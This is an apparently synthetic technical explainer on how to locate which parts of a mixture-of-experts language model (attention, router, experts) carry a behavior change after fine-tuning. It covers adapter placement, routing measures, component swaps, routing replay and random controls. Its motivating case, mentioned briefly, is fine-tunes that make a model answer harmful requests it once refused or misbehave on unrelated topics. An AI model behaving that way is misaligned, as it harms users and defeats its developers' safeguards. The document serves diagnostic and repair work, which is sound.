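# Where Fine-Tuning Changes Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts Models

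## The parts of a mixture-of-experts model and how fine-tuning reaches them

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. In a standard transformer layer, attention carries information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward block processes each position separately. In an MoE model, most layers have many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). The model can therefore store far more weights than it uses on any one token, so its capacity grows faster than its computation per token. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) call this design the standard for scaling large language models.

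Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller and usually narrower dataset. Sometimes the tuned model behaves in ways its developers did not want, such as answering harmful requests it used to refuse or misbehaving on topics that never appeared in the tuning data. Developers looking for the part to inspect or repair have more places to check in an MoE model than in an ordinary "dense" one. The change may be in attention, in an expert that runs on every token, in a few experts that run on some tokens, in the router that chooses the experts, or spread across all of them. Developers can narrow the search without an experiment, because the architecture and the training configuration determine which weights the fine-tune could reach and how much of the data reached each of them.

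### One token through one layer

The model represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight MoE model from Alibaba, the list has 2,048 entries. Layers add to this list instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention first reads the hidden states of the token and the tokens before it, and adds its result to the stream. The router then scores each expert by comparing the updated state with a vector stored for that expert. Only the experts with the top *k* scores run (eight out of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B), and the layer adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the stream.

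In notation close to that of Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, the layer computes, for token $t$:

$$u_t = h_t + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1,\dots,h_t)$$

$$s_{i,t} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\,(u_t \cdot e_i)$$

$$h'_t = u_t + \sum_{j=1}^{M} F_j(u_t) + \sum_{i \in S_t} g_{i,t}\,E_i(u_t)$$

- $h_t$ is the token's hidden state on entering the layer, $u_t$ its state after attention, and $h'_t$ its state on leaving.
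- $e_i$ is the router's stored vector for expert $i$. The softmax turns the raw scores $u_t \cdot e_i$ into probabilities $s_{i,t}$ that add up to one.
- $S_t$ is the set of the $k$ routed experts with the highest probabilities for this token.
- $E_i$ is routed expert $i$, and $g_{i,t}$ is its gate weight, the factor that scales its output.
- $F_j$ is one of $M$ shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router does. $M$ is zero in many models.

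The formulas leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step before attention and before the experts. Dai and colleagues use the probability $s_{i,t}$ itself as the gate weight. Other routers rescale the $k$ selected probabilities so that they sum to one. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this version.

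Dai and colleagues added shared experts because tokens that go to different experts often need some of the same knowledge, which several routed experts would otherwise learn separately. A shared expert runs on every token, so it can hold that knowledge once. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has one shared expert alongside its 128 routed ones, while Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B have none, according to the configurations that Li and colleagues compiled. Attention is therefore the only large component that processes every token within a layer of the Qwen model.

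### What full fine-tuning and adapters train

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Most fine-tunes of large models use something cheaper, and the usual choice is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$ the tuned matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and as many columns as $W$, $B$ has as many rows as $W$ and $r$ columns, $r$ is the rank (a small number, anywhere from 1 to a few hundred), and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. $B$ starts at zero, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains, so before the first training step the adapted model is identical to the original. The saving is large. The matrix that computes attention queries in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 8.4 million weights, and a rank-64 adapter for it has about 393,000.

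An attention adapter changes some or all of the four projections in each attention block (query, key, value and output). A router adapter changes the vectors $e_i$, which directly alters the scores. Across all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a rank-8 router adapter has about 0.84 million weights, while a rank-64 adapter on all four attention projections has 53.5 million.

"Expert adapter" is a more ambiguous term, because it covers at least three constructions. Li and colleagues distinguish updates to each expert's own matrices, a separate small branch beside each expert, and a single branch beside the whole expert block, which runs on every token in the layer. They used the single branch, at rank 256, when they compared attention-only with expert-only training, so their "expert-only" training did not change any individual routed expert. (Their later experiments did train the experts' own matrices.)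 VeOmni's *LoRA Fine-Tuning*, the manual of a training framework, documents another variant, in which all experts in a layer can be set to share one LoRA pair instead of having one pair each. Whether "we tuned the experts" means that particular experts changed depends on which of these the developers used.

The same nominal LoRA rank can also produce very different numbers of trainable weights. Thinking Machines trained a separate LoRA on each expert and divided the nominal rank by the number of active experts, which was eight. In Hugging Face's documentation for its PEFT adapter library, the code example in *LoRA* divides by the total number of experts, with a minimum rank of 1. For a nominal rank of 64 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the first rule gives each expert rank 8, or roughly 315 million trainable expert weights across the model. The second gives each expert rank 1, or roughly 39 million.

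Default settings can also leave the experts out altogether. By default, PEFT places adapters only on the query and value projections of attention. A user who asks for "all linear layers" may still miss the experts, because many MoE implementations, including Qwen3's, store expert weights as one large block of raw parameters that PEFT does not recognize as linear layers. The user has to name those parameters in a separate setting. An investigator with access to the saved adapter should therefore list the matrices it contains before trusting any description of it. If the developers merged the adapter into the model, which Hugging Face recommends for expert adapters because unmerged ones slow down generation, subtracting the base weights from the tuned ones shows which matrices the adapter changed.

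Developers can also pick individual experts by hand. Khandelwal and colleagues adapted OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, to new languages by training less than 2% of its weights, all in selected experts in the last two layers. They call some of these experts "shared experts", meaning routed experts that activate often in every language, not the always-active block $F_j$.

### Why an attention update changes the choice of experts

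The router scores $u_t$, the state after attention, so a fine-tune that trains only attention can change which experts a token uses, even though the router and experts are frozen. The vectors $e_i$ stay the same, but the update shifts $u_t$ by $\delta$, which changes expert $i$'s raw score by $\delta \cdot e_i$. Expert $j$, ranked just below the selected experts, replaces selected expert $i$ when $\delta \cdot (e_j - e_i)$ exceeds the gap between their original scores. For example, suppose the model selects eight experts, and the eighth-ranked scores 1.30 and the ninth 1.27. An update that lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02 swaps them. Even when no experts swap, the gate weights still shift a little.

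Gaps of this size seem to be common. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) reports that, across almost 120,000 token positions in OLMoE, quantizing the model to 4-bit integers changed an average of 0.53 of the eight experts selected per token, while 8-bit rounding changed 0.22. In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a problem in reinforcement learning, where one software engine generates text and another trains on it. Small differences between the two engines can send the same token to different experts. Rounding error is much less targeted than fine-tuning, but if it can change which experts are selected, a trained change to attention very likely will too.

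A change in which experts are selected may not matter. In the OLMoE measurements, sending a token to its ninth-best expert instead of its eighth-best reduced performance very little, because the two are nearly interchangeable at that point in the ranking. Changed expert selections are therefore weak evidence that the selection itself caused a change in behavior, so measurements of routing drift need to be paired with causal tests.

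Routing also affects attention in the next layer. Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Aware Routing*, trained only OLMoE's routing parameters and froze the rest of the model. Even so, attention in the following layer concentrated more heavily on "attention sinks", tokens that receive a large share of attention. The effect travels through the residual stream, which carries each layer's output to the next.

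An adapter that changes only the experts cannot alter expert selection in the first MoE layer, because that layer's router and everything before it are unchanged. On the same input text, the selections in that layer should therefore match the base model's, up to numerical noise. If they differ by more than that, the fine-tune changed something other than the experts.

### Where the weights are

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a convenient example because its configuration is public and simple. It has 48 identical layers, a hidden size of 2,048, and 128 routed experts per layer, each with an internal width of 768. Each expert has three matrices (gate, up and down) of 2,048 × 768 weights, for a total of 4.7 million weights per expert.

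The model's attention has 32 query heads of size 128, so the query projection is 4,096 wide, twice the hidden size. It has only four key heads and four value heads, so those projections are each 512 wide. In each layer, the query and output projections together have 16.8 million weights, and the key and value projections have 2.1 million. The total is 18.9 million, compared with the 10.5 million it would be if the queries were only as wide as the hidden state. The router is a single 2,048 × 128 matrix.

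| Part | Weights per layer | All 48 layers | Share of the model | Active per token, per layer | Share of active layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 604.0 million | 28.99 billion | 95% | 37.7 million | 66% |
| Attention | 18.9 million | 0.91 billion | 3% | 18.9 million | 33% |
| Router | 0.26 million | 0.013 billion | 0.04% | 0.26 million | 0.5% |

The rows sum to 29.9 billion weights. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the model's published totals as 30.5 billion weights, with 3.3 billion active per token. Almost all of the 0.6 billion difference is in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

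The two percentage columns differ because each token uses only 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. Attention makes up 3% of the model's weights but a third of the layer weights that act on a given token, and those attention weights are the same for every token. An attention-only adapter therefore acts on every token in every layer, though someone who looked for behavior changes in proportion to the number of weights would mostly overlook attention.

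### How much of the data each expert receives

If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would process 8/128 (6.25%) of them in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 8/64 (12.5%) in OLMoE.

The same fraction applies to training. When the router does not select an expert for a token, that expert's term is missing from the sum in the layer formula, so the token contributes no direct gradient (the signal the optimizer uses to adjust weights) to that expert, as Jin and colleagues explain. A fine-tuning set of one million tokens thus trains attention on all one million but, under even load, trains each expert on about 62,500. The gate weight also multiplies each selected expert's gradient, so a token has a weaker effect on the expert ranked eighth than on the one ranked first. Full fine-tuning makes every expert trainable, but the router still determines which tokens each one is trained on.

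Every token passes through the router, but the top-*k* cut is a yes-or-no decision and has no gradient. The router instead learns through the gate weights of the experts that ran. When those weights are rescaled to sum to one, the scores of the unselected experts cancel out of the formula, so the token provides no direct signal that another expert would have done better.

Even load is something developers have to enforce. Left alone, a router tends to favor a few experts, which then get more training and attract still more tokens, while the rest stay undertrained. Uneven load also slows down hardware that spreads experts across many chips. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), the paper behind the sparsely gated MoE layer, already added balancing penalties to the training objective, and models trained without any came out much worse. A common current form, in Dai and colleagues' notation,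 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bal}} = \alpha_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of routed experts, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives expert $i$, and $f_i$ is the share of tokens that select expert $i$, scaled so that perfectly even load gives $f_i = 1$. The constant $\alpha_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. With even load the sum equals 1. If every token went to the same eight of 128 experts with nearly all the probability on them, it would approach 16. *OLMoE* (2024) uses a weight of 0.01 for its version and concedes that the penalty constrains the model by forcing it to use all experts about equally. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) drops the penalty. That method keeps a bias term for each expert and adjusts it, as *Function Over Form* (2026) summarizes the rule, in proportion to how far the expert's load departs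 from the even share.

These methods balance load over the text developers apply them to, and a fine-tuning set is usually much narrower. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, trained models that pick four routed experts from 64 or 160 and compared two ways of applying the load-balancing penalty. When they balanced load within each small batch, which holds only a few documents, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15, even on code or math. When they balanced it over the full, mixed batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on math text. The second method also produced better models, so developers have good reason to use it. A model trained that way can spread its pretraining data evenly across experts and still route a math dataset mostly to a subset of them.

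Fine-tuning often omits the penalty; Li and colleagues set it to zero in all their experiments except those that tested it. The 6.25% figure is therefore best read as a baseline. In a million-token fine-tuning set, an expert that the router picks for 20% of tokens trains on 200,000 tokens, while an expert picked for 0.1% trains on 1,000.

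## How to test whether a behavior change is localized

The amount of data an expert trains on does not determine how much it matters. An expert that trained on 1,000 tokens could be the one that produces a new behavior, while one that trained on 200,000 could have no part in it. People who ask where a fine-tune changed a model may mean any of three questions, which are easy to confuse:

- Which parts could the fine-tune change? The placement determines this, and a list of the trained matrices answers it.
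- Which parts did it change? A comparison of the two models' weights, routing or layer outputs answers this.
- Which parts carry the behavior? This takes an experiment: change the part, run the model, and measure the behavior again.

A developer might train adapters on attention and on every expert and find that the expert weights changed most, but that removing only the attention adapter ends the bad behavior.

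### Measures of change

In the formulas below, a prime marks the tuned model. The simplest measure is the relative change in a weight matrix:

$$\frac{\lVert W'-W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the original matrix's norm matters because raw totals depend mostly on the number of weights. If a fine-tune moved every weight in Qwen3-30B-A3B by the same amount, the experts would make up 97% of the summed squared change. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) reports this pattern in a medical fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, a dense model, where the feed-forward blocks held 87.4% of the parameters compared and 87.8% of the total change.

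Relative weight change does not measure whether the model uses the changed weights. If the router never selects an expert on the test prompts, that expert cannot affect the answers to them, no matter how much its weights changed.

The next measure compares expert utilization. Let $q_i$ be expert $i$'s utilization divided by $k$, so that the values in a layer sum to one. The shift is the total variation distance:

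$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_i |q'_i-q_i|$$

The total variation (TV) distance between the base and fine-tuned models' expert-utilization distributions runs from 0 to 1. It equals the fraction of expert assignments that would have to move to restore the base model's distribution. TV misses tokens that swap experts. For example, it is zero if all the code tokens move from expert 5 to expert 9 and an equal number of math tokens move the other way. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, treat utilization as only a sanity check because all the training methods they compared scored in the same range.

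Top-*k* overlap catches such trades, because it compares the selected experts token by token:

$$\mathrm{overlap}_t=\frac{|S'_t\cap S_t|}{k}$$

Investigators usually average the overlap between sets of selected experts over tokens and layers. This measure ignores the experts' order and gate weights. In *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a change in training method altered the top-ranked expert for 13.6% of tokens but only 7.1% of the top-eight set, or about half an expert per token.

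KL divergence compares the full router probabilities:

$$D_t=\sum_i s_{i,t}\,\log\frac{s_{i,t}}{s'_{i,t}}$$

The KL divergence between the base and tuned models' routing distributions can register a shift before any expert changes rank. It also counts shifts among experts that do not run, even though those shifts do not affect the layer's output. KL divergence is not symmetric, so a reported value needs a direction (here, from base to tuned).

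These routing measures are meaningful only if both models process the same text. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B stopped writing out its reasoning after it was adapted to a labeling task. Its overall expert load changed largely because those tokens were gone.

Routing measures also leave out what the experts compute. To measure changes in the layer's output, the weighted sum of its expert outputs, an investigator can compute $\lVert y'_t-y_t\rVert/\lVert y_t\rVert$, where $y_t$ and $y'_t$ are the outputs before and after fine-tuning. Output and routing measures can rank training methods differently. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced a training method that keeps a few experts active on every token. The method changed router probabilities less than ordinary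 fine-tuning did, but changed layer outputs more.

Output divergence has the opposite weakness, since it lumps several causes together. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, split it exactly into a routing term and a content term for two runs of one model. Fine-tuned experts need one more term, for the changed weights:

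$$y'_t-y_t=\underbrace{\sum_i (g'_i-g_i)\,E_i(u)}_{\text{routing}}+\underbrace{\sum_i g'_i\,[E_i(u')-E_i(u)]}_{\text{input}}+\underbrace{\sum_i g'_i\,[E'_i(u')-E_i(u')]}_{\text{expert weights}}$$

Here $g_i$ is zero for experts that do not run, and the sums omit the token index. The split depends on the order of the substitutions, so an investigator has to pick one order and use it throughout.

Caruzzo and colleagues ran seven MoE models on questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. The weights were the same in both runs, so only the routing and input terms applied. The routing term was 8.5% to 13.9% of the layer's output, but only 1.9% to 6.1% of the residual stream that later layers read. When they injected the routing term alone into three of the models, it changed 3.1% to 4.0% of next-token choices, and random noise of the same size changed 58% to 74% as many. The input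 term's effect depended much more on its exact direction. It was 5.6 to 80 times the effect of equal-sized noise, compared with roughly 1.5 to 2 times for the routing term. These results come from changing the prompt, and the routing changes caused by fine-tuning may well be less like random noise in their effect.

### Swapping components in both directions

Before looking inside the model, the investigator running the causal test fixes the prompts, the sampling settings, the rule for scoring an answer as bad, and a separate rule for scoring it as coherent.

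The next step is to check the swapping code on cases with known answers. Replacing a part with itself should change nothing, and transferring the whole update should reproduce the tuned model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swapped attention patterns between checkpoints, and its self-swap matched the original outputs to four decimal places. In *Beyond Endpoint Gains*, transferring the full set of matrices under study reproduced 97% of the medical gain in a second model, Gemma-3-4B. If it had reproduced only 50%, the experiments on individual parts would have had much less of the gain to explain.

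A component swap then builds a hybrid of the two models. In the notation of *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023):

$$\bar\theta=\gamma\odot\theta'+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta$$

The mask $\gamma$ is 1 for each weight taken from the tuned model and 0 for each taken from the base model. If the adapter is unmerged, you can revert a part by deleting its adapter matrices.

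Adding a tuned part to the base model tests whether that part is enough to produce the behavior. Reverting the part in the tuned model tests whether the rest of the fine-tune can produce the behavior without it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to explain why the two tests can give different results. Suppose a behavior needs both the attention update and the expert update (an AND gate). Adding either one alone doesn't produce the behavior, but reverting either one removes it. If either update is enough (an OR gate), adding either one produces the behavior, and reverting only one doesn't remove it. Someone who only reverts parts would then wrongly conclude that neither update matters.

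In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on dense models fine-tuned on invented facts about films. Using the fine-tuned weights only while the model processed the first actor's name and the final token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those positions left accuracy near zero, and the two results together are much stronger evidence of localization than either is alone.

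They also explain why they swapped weights instead of activations (a part's outputs). An attention block's output in the tuned model already reflects every change in earlier layers, so copying it into the base model transfers the effects of those changes too. Swapped weights compute a new output from the input they get in the model that receives them. Swapping weights is also closer to a repair that a developer can ship.

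Swapping only one part can separate parts that adapted to each other, so combinations need testing as well. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary* swapped routers between two trained MoE models. The better model's router improved the weaker model, and the weaker model's router hurt the better one, but neither hybrid performed as well as the original better model.

### Replaying the base model's expert choices

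Reverting attention in a tuned MoE model changes both what the experts receive and which experts run, because the router reads the state after attention. Routing replay separates the two:

1. Run the base model on a text and record the selected experts and gate weights for every token and layer.
2. Run the tuned model on the same text, forcing it to use the recorded experts but letting its own router set their gate weights.
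3. Repeat with the recorded gate weights as well, and then with the tuned model's own experts but gate weights from the base model's router scores.
4. Do the reverse, replaying the tuned model's choices in the base model.

If the tuned model still shows the behavior when it uses the base model's expert choices and gate weights, the behavior did not need the change in routing. During free generation the two models soon write different text, so the investigator either scores a fixed answer or runs the base model on the tuned model's text at every step to get its routing choices.

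Aleksandrov and colleagues ran this kind of replay on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They kept its weights frozen and trained either 500 artificial input tokens (prompt tuning) or 500 artificial keys and values in every attention layer (prefix tuning). On a task of labeling online comments, this raised the model's F1 score from 0.46 to 0.83 with prompt tuning and 0.81 with prefix tuning. On the user's message, the adapted models replaced more than a fifth of the base model's selected experts. But replaying the adapted model's choices and gate weights in the base model did not raise F1 for prompt tuning, and raised it by only 0.034 for prefix tuning, about a tenth of the gap. Replaying the base model's choices in the adapted models lowered F1 by 0.014 and 0.023, respectively, while swapping in equal numbers of random experts lowered it by 0.015 and 0.010. Most of the routing drift on those tokens therefore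 seems to have been a by-product of the tuning rather than a cause of the improvement. The replay did not cover the tokens the model generated, so expert choices there may still matter.

The same team then trained only the router of the base model. The score rose from 0.46 to 0.80, although this shifted expert utilization less than prompt or prefix tuning had. So routing changes can produce most of this improvement, even though they produced almost none of it in the adapted models. A finding about which part of a model carries a behavior after one fine-tune may not hold for another fine-tune of the same model on the same task.

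Gate weights need separate runs because they can account for most of a gain, as in the prefix-tuning replay, where they alone supplied 0.031 of the 0.034. The perplexity results (perplexity is a measure of prediction error) in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) could suggest that only the choice of experts is worth testing. Discarding the gate weights but keeping the router's choices raised perplexity by 50%, while picking experts at random raised it by 1,667%.

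### Comparing with random parts

A large part of a model can pass a swap test just because it is large. In *Beyond Endpoint Gains*, adding the tuned feed-forward weights to base Gemma reproduced 70% of the medical gain. Random sets of matrices from the same update averaged 81% when matched for number of parameters and 56% when matched for the size of the update. In the Qwen pair, the feed-forward weights reproduced 102% of the gain, and both kinds of random set did slightly better.

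This control is less informative when the part under test is large, which matters more for MoE models. A random set holding 87% of a model's parameters must consist mostly of feed-forward weights, so it cannot differ much from the part under test. For "all experts" in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a size-matched random set would be almost the whole model. The control is more informative for smaller parts, where an investigator can compare attention with randomly chosen expert matrices of the same total size, or five suspected experts with five others.

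Controls for individual experts should come from the same layers, since layers differ in what they do. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) describes a simple version, which applies the identical intervention to the same number of randomly chosen experts in each layer. Matching token load also makes sense, because an expert that runs on 0.1% of tokens is a poor control for one that runs on 20%.

For routing, the control can be a perturbation of equal size or the routes from another text. *RouteVerify* (2026) swapped routing across all layers in nine MoE models that were checking reasoning for errors. The swap flipped 6% to 23% of their verdicts, compared with 3% to 11% for random changes of equal size, so the routing mattered. But routes from a different problem with the same type of error flipped more, 7% to 35%. Without that second control, the effect of the original swap might have looked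 specific to the problem.

A localization test needs more than one random control set, and a failed control can be useful. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, swapping a middle band of layers transferred about 72% of one model's response to biasing cues. Swapping two random sets of layers transferred 63% to 74%, so the result failed the specificity rule chosen in advance. Both random sets happened to include layer 17, which is outside the middle band but turned out to be part of the mechanism.

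### What it means to "account for" a behavior

The following numbers are invented. A fine-tune updates attention and the experts, and an investigator tests all four combinations:

| Attention | Experts | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| base | base | 0% |
| tuned | base | 4% |
| base | tuned | 6% |
| tuned | tuned | 20% |

Adding the attention update to the base model raises the rate of bad answers by 4 percentage points. Reverting it in the tuned model lowers the rate by 14 points, from 20% to 6%. Attention therefore appears to account for a fifth of the behavior in the first test and 70% in the second. Adding the expert update raises the rate by 6 points, and reverting it lowers the rate by 16. The two tests differ because 10 points appear only when both updates are present.

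The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides such joint effects evenly. It averages a part's contribution over every order in which one could add the parts. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives the general formula, where $v(S)$ is the measured behavior with the set of parts $S$ tuned and $N$ is the set of all parts:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

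With two parts, each part's share is the average of its adding and reverting results. Attention gets (4 + 14)/2 = 9 points and the experts get (6 + 16)/2 = 11, which sum to the total of 20. Testing the router as a third part would take eight combinations, and testing a shared expert as a fourth would take 16.

The average does not predict the result of any repair. No swap in this example removes 9 points. Suppose instead that attention alone had produced 17% bad answers and the experts alone 19%, with both still at 20%. The Shapley values would again be 9 and 11, but reverting attention would remove only 1 point, because the experts alone would still produce 19% bad answers. Someone choosing what to revert therefore needs the four measurements rather than the two averages.

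Real networks show both patterns. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four roles in a search agent. With one model, training the reasoning role alone added 18.8 points and its Shapley value was 20.6, so joint effects hardly mattered. In another case, training the reasoning role contributed only when the trained model also controlled the agent's decisions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes redundancy in a dense model that completes sentences with the right name. Disabling its three main attention heads cut the score by only 0.28, because backup heads took over. Disabling the backups too cut it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of disabling each of the eleven heads alone.

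Joint effects also depend on how one scores the behavior. If a model gives a bad answer only once some internal quantity passes a threshold, two updates can each add to that quantity independently and still have a large joint effect on the percentage of bad answers. So the 10 shared points do not prove that the attention and expert updates do more than add to the same quantity.

Sampling error also remains, because a complete table makes the Shapley arithmetic exact but does not reduce the noise in each measurement (*Verify Claims, Not Scores*, 2026). With two parts, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their solo results, here 6% minus 4%, which is a difference of two answers on 100 prompts.

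### Common errors

Coherence needs its own score, reported next to the behavior, because a swap that breaks the model also stops it from giving harmful answers. If the test counts only harmful answers, the broken model will look repaired. MoE models can break easily. Among the 6,144 routed experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Aleksandrov and colleagues found three that produce extreme outputs and create the model's attention sinks. Removing just those three left the base model and nearly every adapted version unable to give a readable answer, even though the router sends them no more than about an average share of tokens.

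Results from a single training seed can mislead even when the behavior looks stable. In the same experiments, two prefixes trained at different learning rates both scored 0.81, but removing the three experts broke one adapted model and barely affected the other. Repeating the second recipe with two more seeds produced models in which all three experts still gave their usual extreme outputs.

Unequal parameter counts distort comparisons between an attention-only and an expert-only fine-tune. At the same nominal rank, the expert adapters can have about six times as many weights as the attention adapter, so if the expert-only model shows more of the unwanted behavior, the extra capacity may be the reason. Even with equal parameter counts, this comparison answers a different question from a component swap, because a model trained with only attention adapters can learn in attention what a joint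 fine-tune would have put in the experts.

The last error is to test parts on the same prompts used to select them. Suppose that none of the 6,144 experts affects a behavior, and that each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best-looking expert will still appear to reduce the behavior by about 11 points. Retesting it on fresh prompts would show that the effect is noise. For this reason, Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, chose attention heads on 50 prompts, then tested replacing them on nine others and compared the results with those for ten random sets of heads per model.

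## What experts specialize in and what routing reveals

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 routed experts, too many to swap one at a time with fresh prompts and random controls for each, so investigators need a shortlist. The way to get one with the least compute is to run two kinds of text through the model, such as harmful and harmless requests, and pick the experts the model uses more for one kind. This works only if an expert's routing preference is a good guide to what the expert does, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

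### What the router responds to

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes two views of what experts specialize in. *OLMoE* and Dai and colleagues report experts that prefer broad domains such as biology or code, while the papers on the OpenMoE and Mixtral models report that routing mostly follows individual tokens or syntax.

The domain view has some causal support. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored each expert in three MoE models by how often and how confidently the router chose it on sentiment labeling, school math and a general-knowledge exam. Only a minority were domain experts, meaning that the router clearly favored them for one kind of text. Scaling down the router scores of the sentiment experts lowered DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy on sentiment labeling from 60.8% to 55.6%. The paper also identified "driver" experts, whose router scores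 most affect the model's output. Scaling down their scores lowered accuracy more, to 51.5%, although in Mixtral the domain experts mattered slightly more than the drivers. The two groups can overlap, but the model's answer doesn't necessarily depend on the experts that the router favors.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing preferences come from the geometry of hidden states. The router is linear, so the raw scores that expert $i$ gets on two tokens $s$ and $t$ can differ only as much as the hidden states do:

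$$|u_s\cdot e_i-u_t\cdot e_i|=|(u_s-u_t)\cdot e_i|\le\lVert u_s-u_t\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert$$

Tokens with similar hidden states therefore get similar scores and mostly the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter bound, based on the directions in which real hidden states vary most. But tokens with the same scores can have very different hidden states. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden state has 2,048 dimensions and each router has only 128 vectors, so two states can differ along at least 1,920 dimensions without changing any score.

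Wang and colleagues tested five models and found that web text and math text differed more in their hidden states, and in the experts they used, than two samples of the same kind of text did. Such differences in hidden states can produce a domain preference even if no expert holds special knowledge of the domain.

Token identity and context both affect routing, but at different depths. The same team compared how GPT-OSS-20B routes the word "apple" in everyday text and in code. The selected experts largely matched in the first layer and diverged in later layers, where attention has mixed in more of the surrounding text. OpenMoE's developers had found that their model's routing ignored context, which Wang and colleagues attributed to too little training.

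Style can affect routing as much as content does. Two different models' solutions to the same competition math problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same overlap as between one model's solutions to different problems.

Routing on a prompt can also poorly predict routing on the answer. In its later layers, GPT-OSS-20B used nearly the same experts to process an exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon, but the routing diverged as the model generated its answer to the question. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts alone, but by much more on text that included completions. An investigator who records routing only on prompts could therefore drop an expert that matters for the answer.

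How far experts specialize by domain also depends on how developers train the model. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages and measured routing purity:

$$\text{purity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of all tokens that go to expert $i$, and $f_i^d$ is the part of that share that comes from language $d$. Purity is 1 if each expert receives tokens from only one language and 1/8 if every expert's tokens are split evenly among the eight languages. Models that balanced load within each text had to give up either purity or an even load, while balancing over many texts allowed more of both. This agrees with the results of Qiu and colleagues on code and math.

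Falke and colleagues reserved experts for each language and got the lowest prediction error when they sent only half of the tokens, those easiest to identify by language, to their language's experts. The router assigned the rest, such as digits, punctuation and names, without this restriction. Forcing every token to follow its language gave the worst result, even though languages are such distinct domains.

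In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured how many subjects one expert covers, using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features that each tend to have one meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning among about 50 clusters. An expert with a single domain would have all 20 in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. The averages were 11.3 for GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 for OLMoE, so experts have some theme but cover many unrelated subjects. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. Subjects that rarely appear together may be able to share an expert because they seldom interfere with each other.

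Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Their automatically written descriptions predicted the activity of most experts well, with F1 scores above 0.8. But Lasy and colleagues applied the same method in a harder test, with fewer positive examples and stricter matching. It scored 0.38 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 on OLMoE, while their own descriptions scored 0.49 and 0.60.

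Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of examples. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the passages where its output was largest, while Lasy and colleagues looked for all the features that send tokens to it. The same expert could look like a specialist in the first analysis and a generalist in the second.

### Domain neurons in mixed experts

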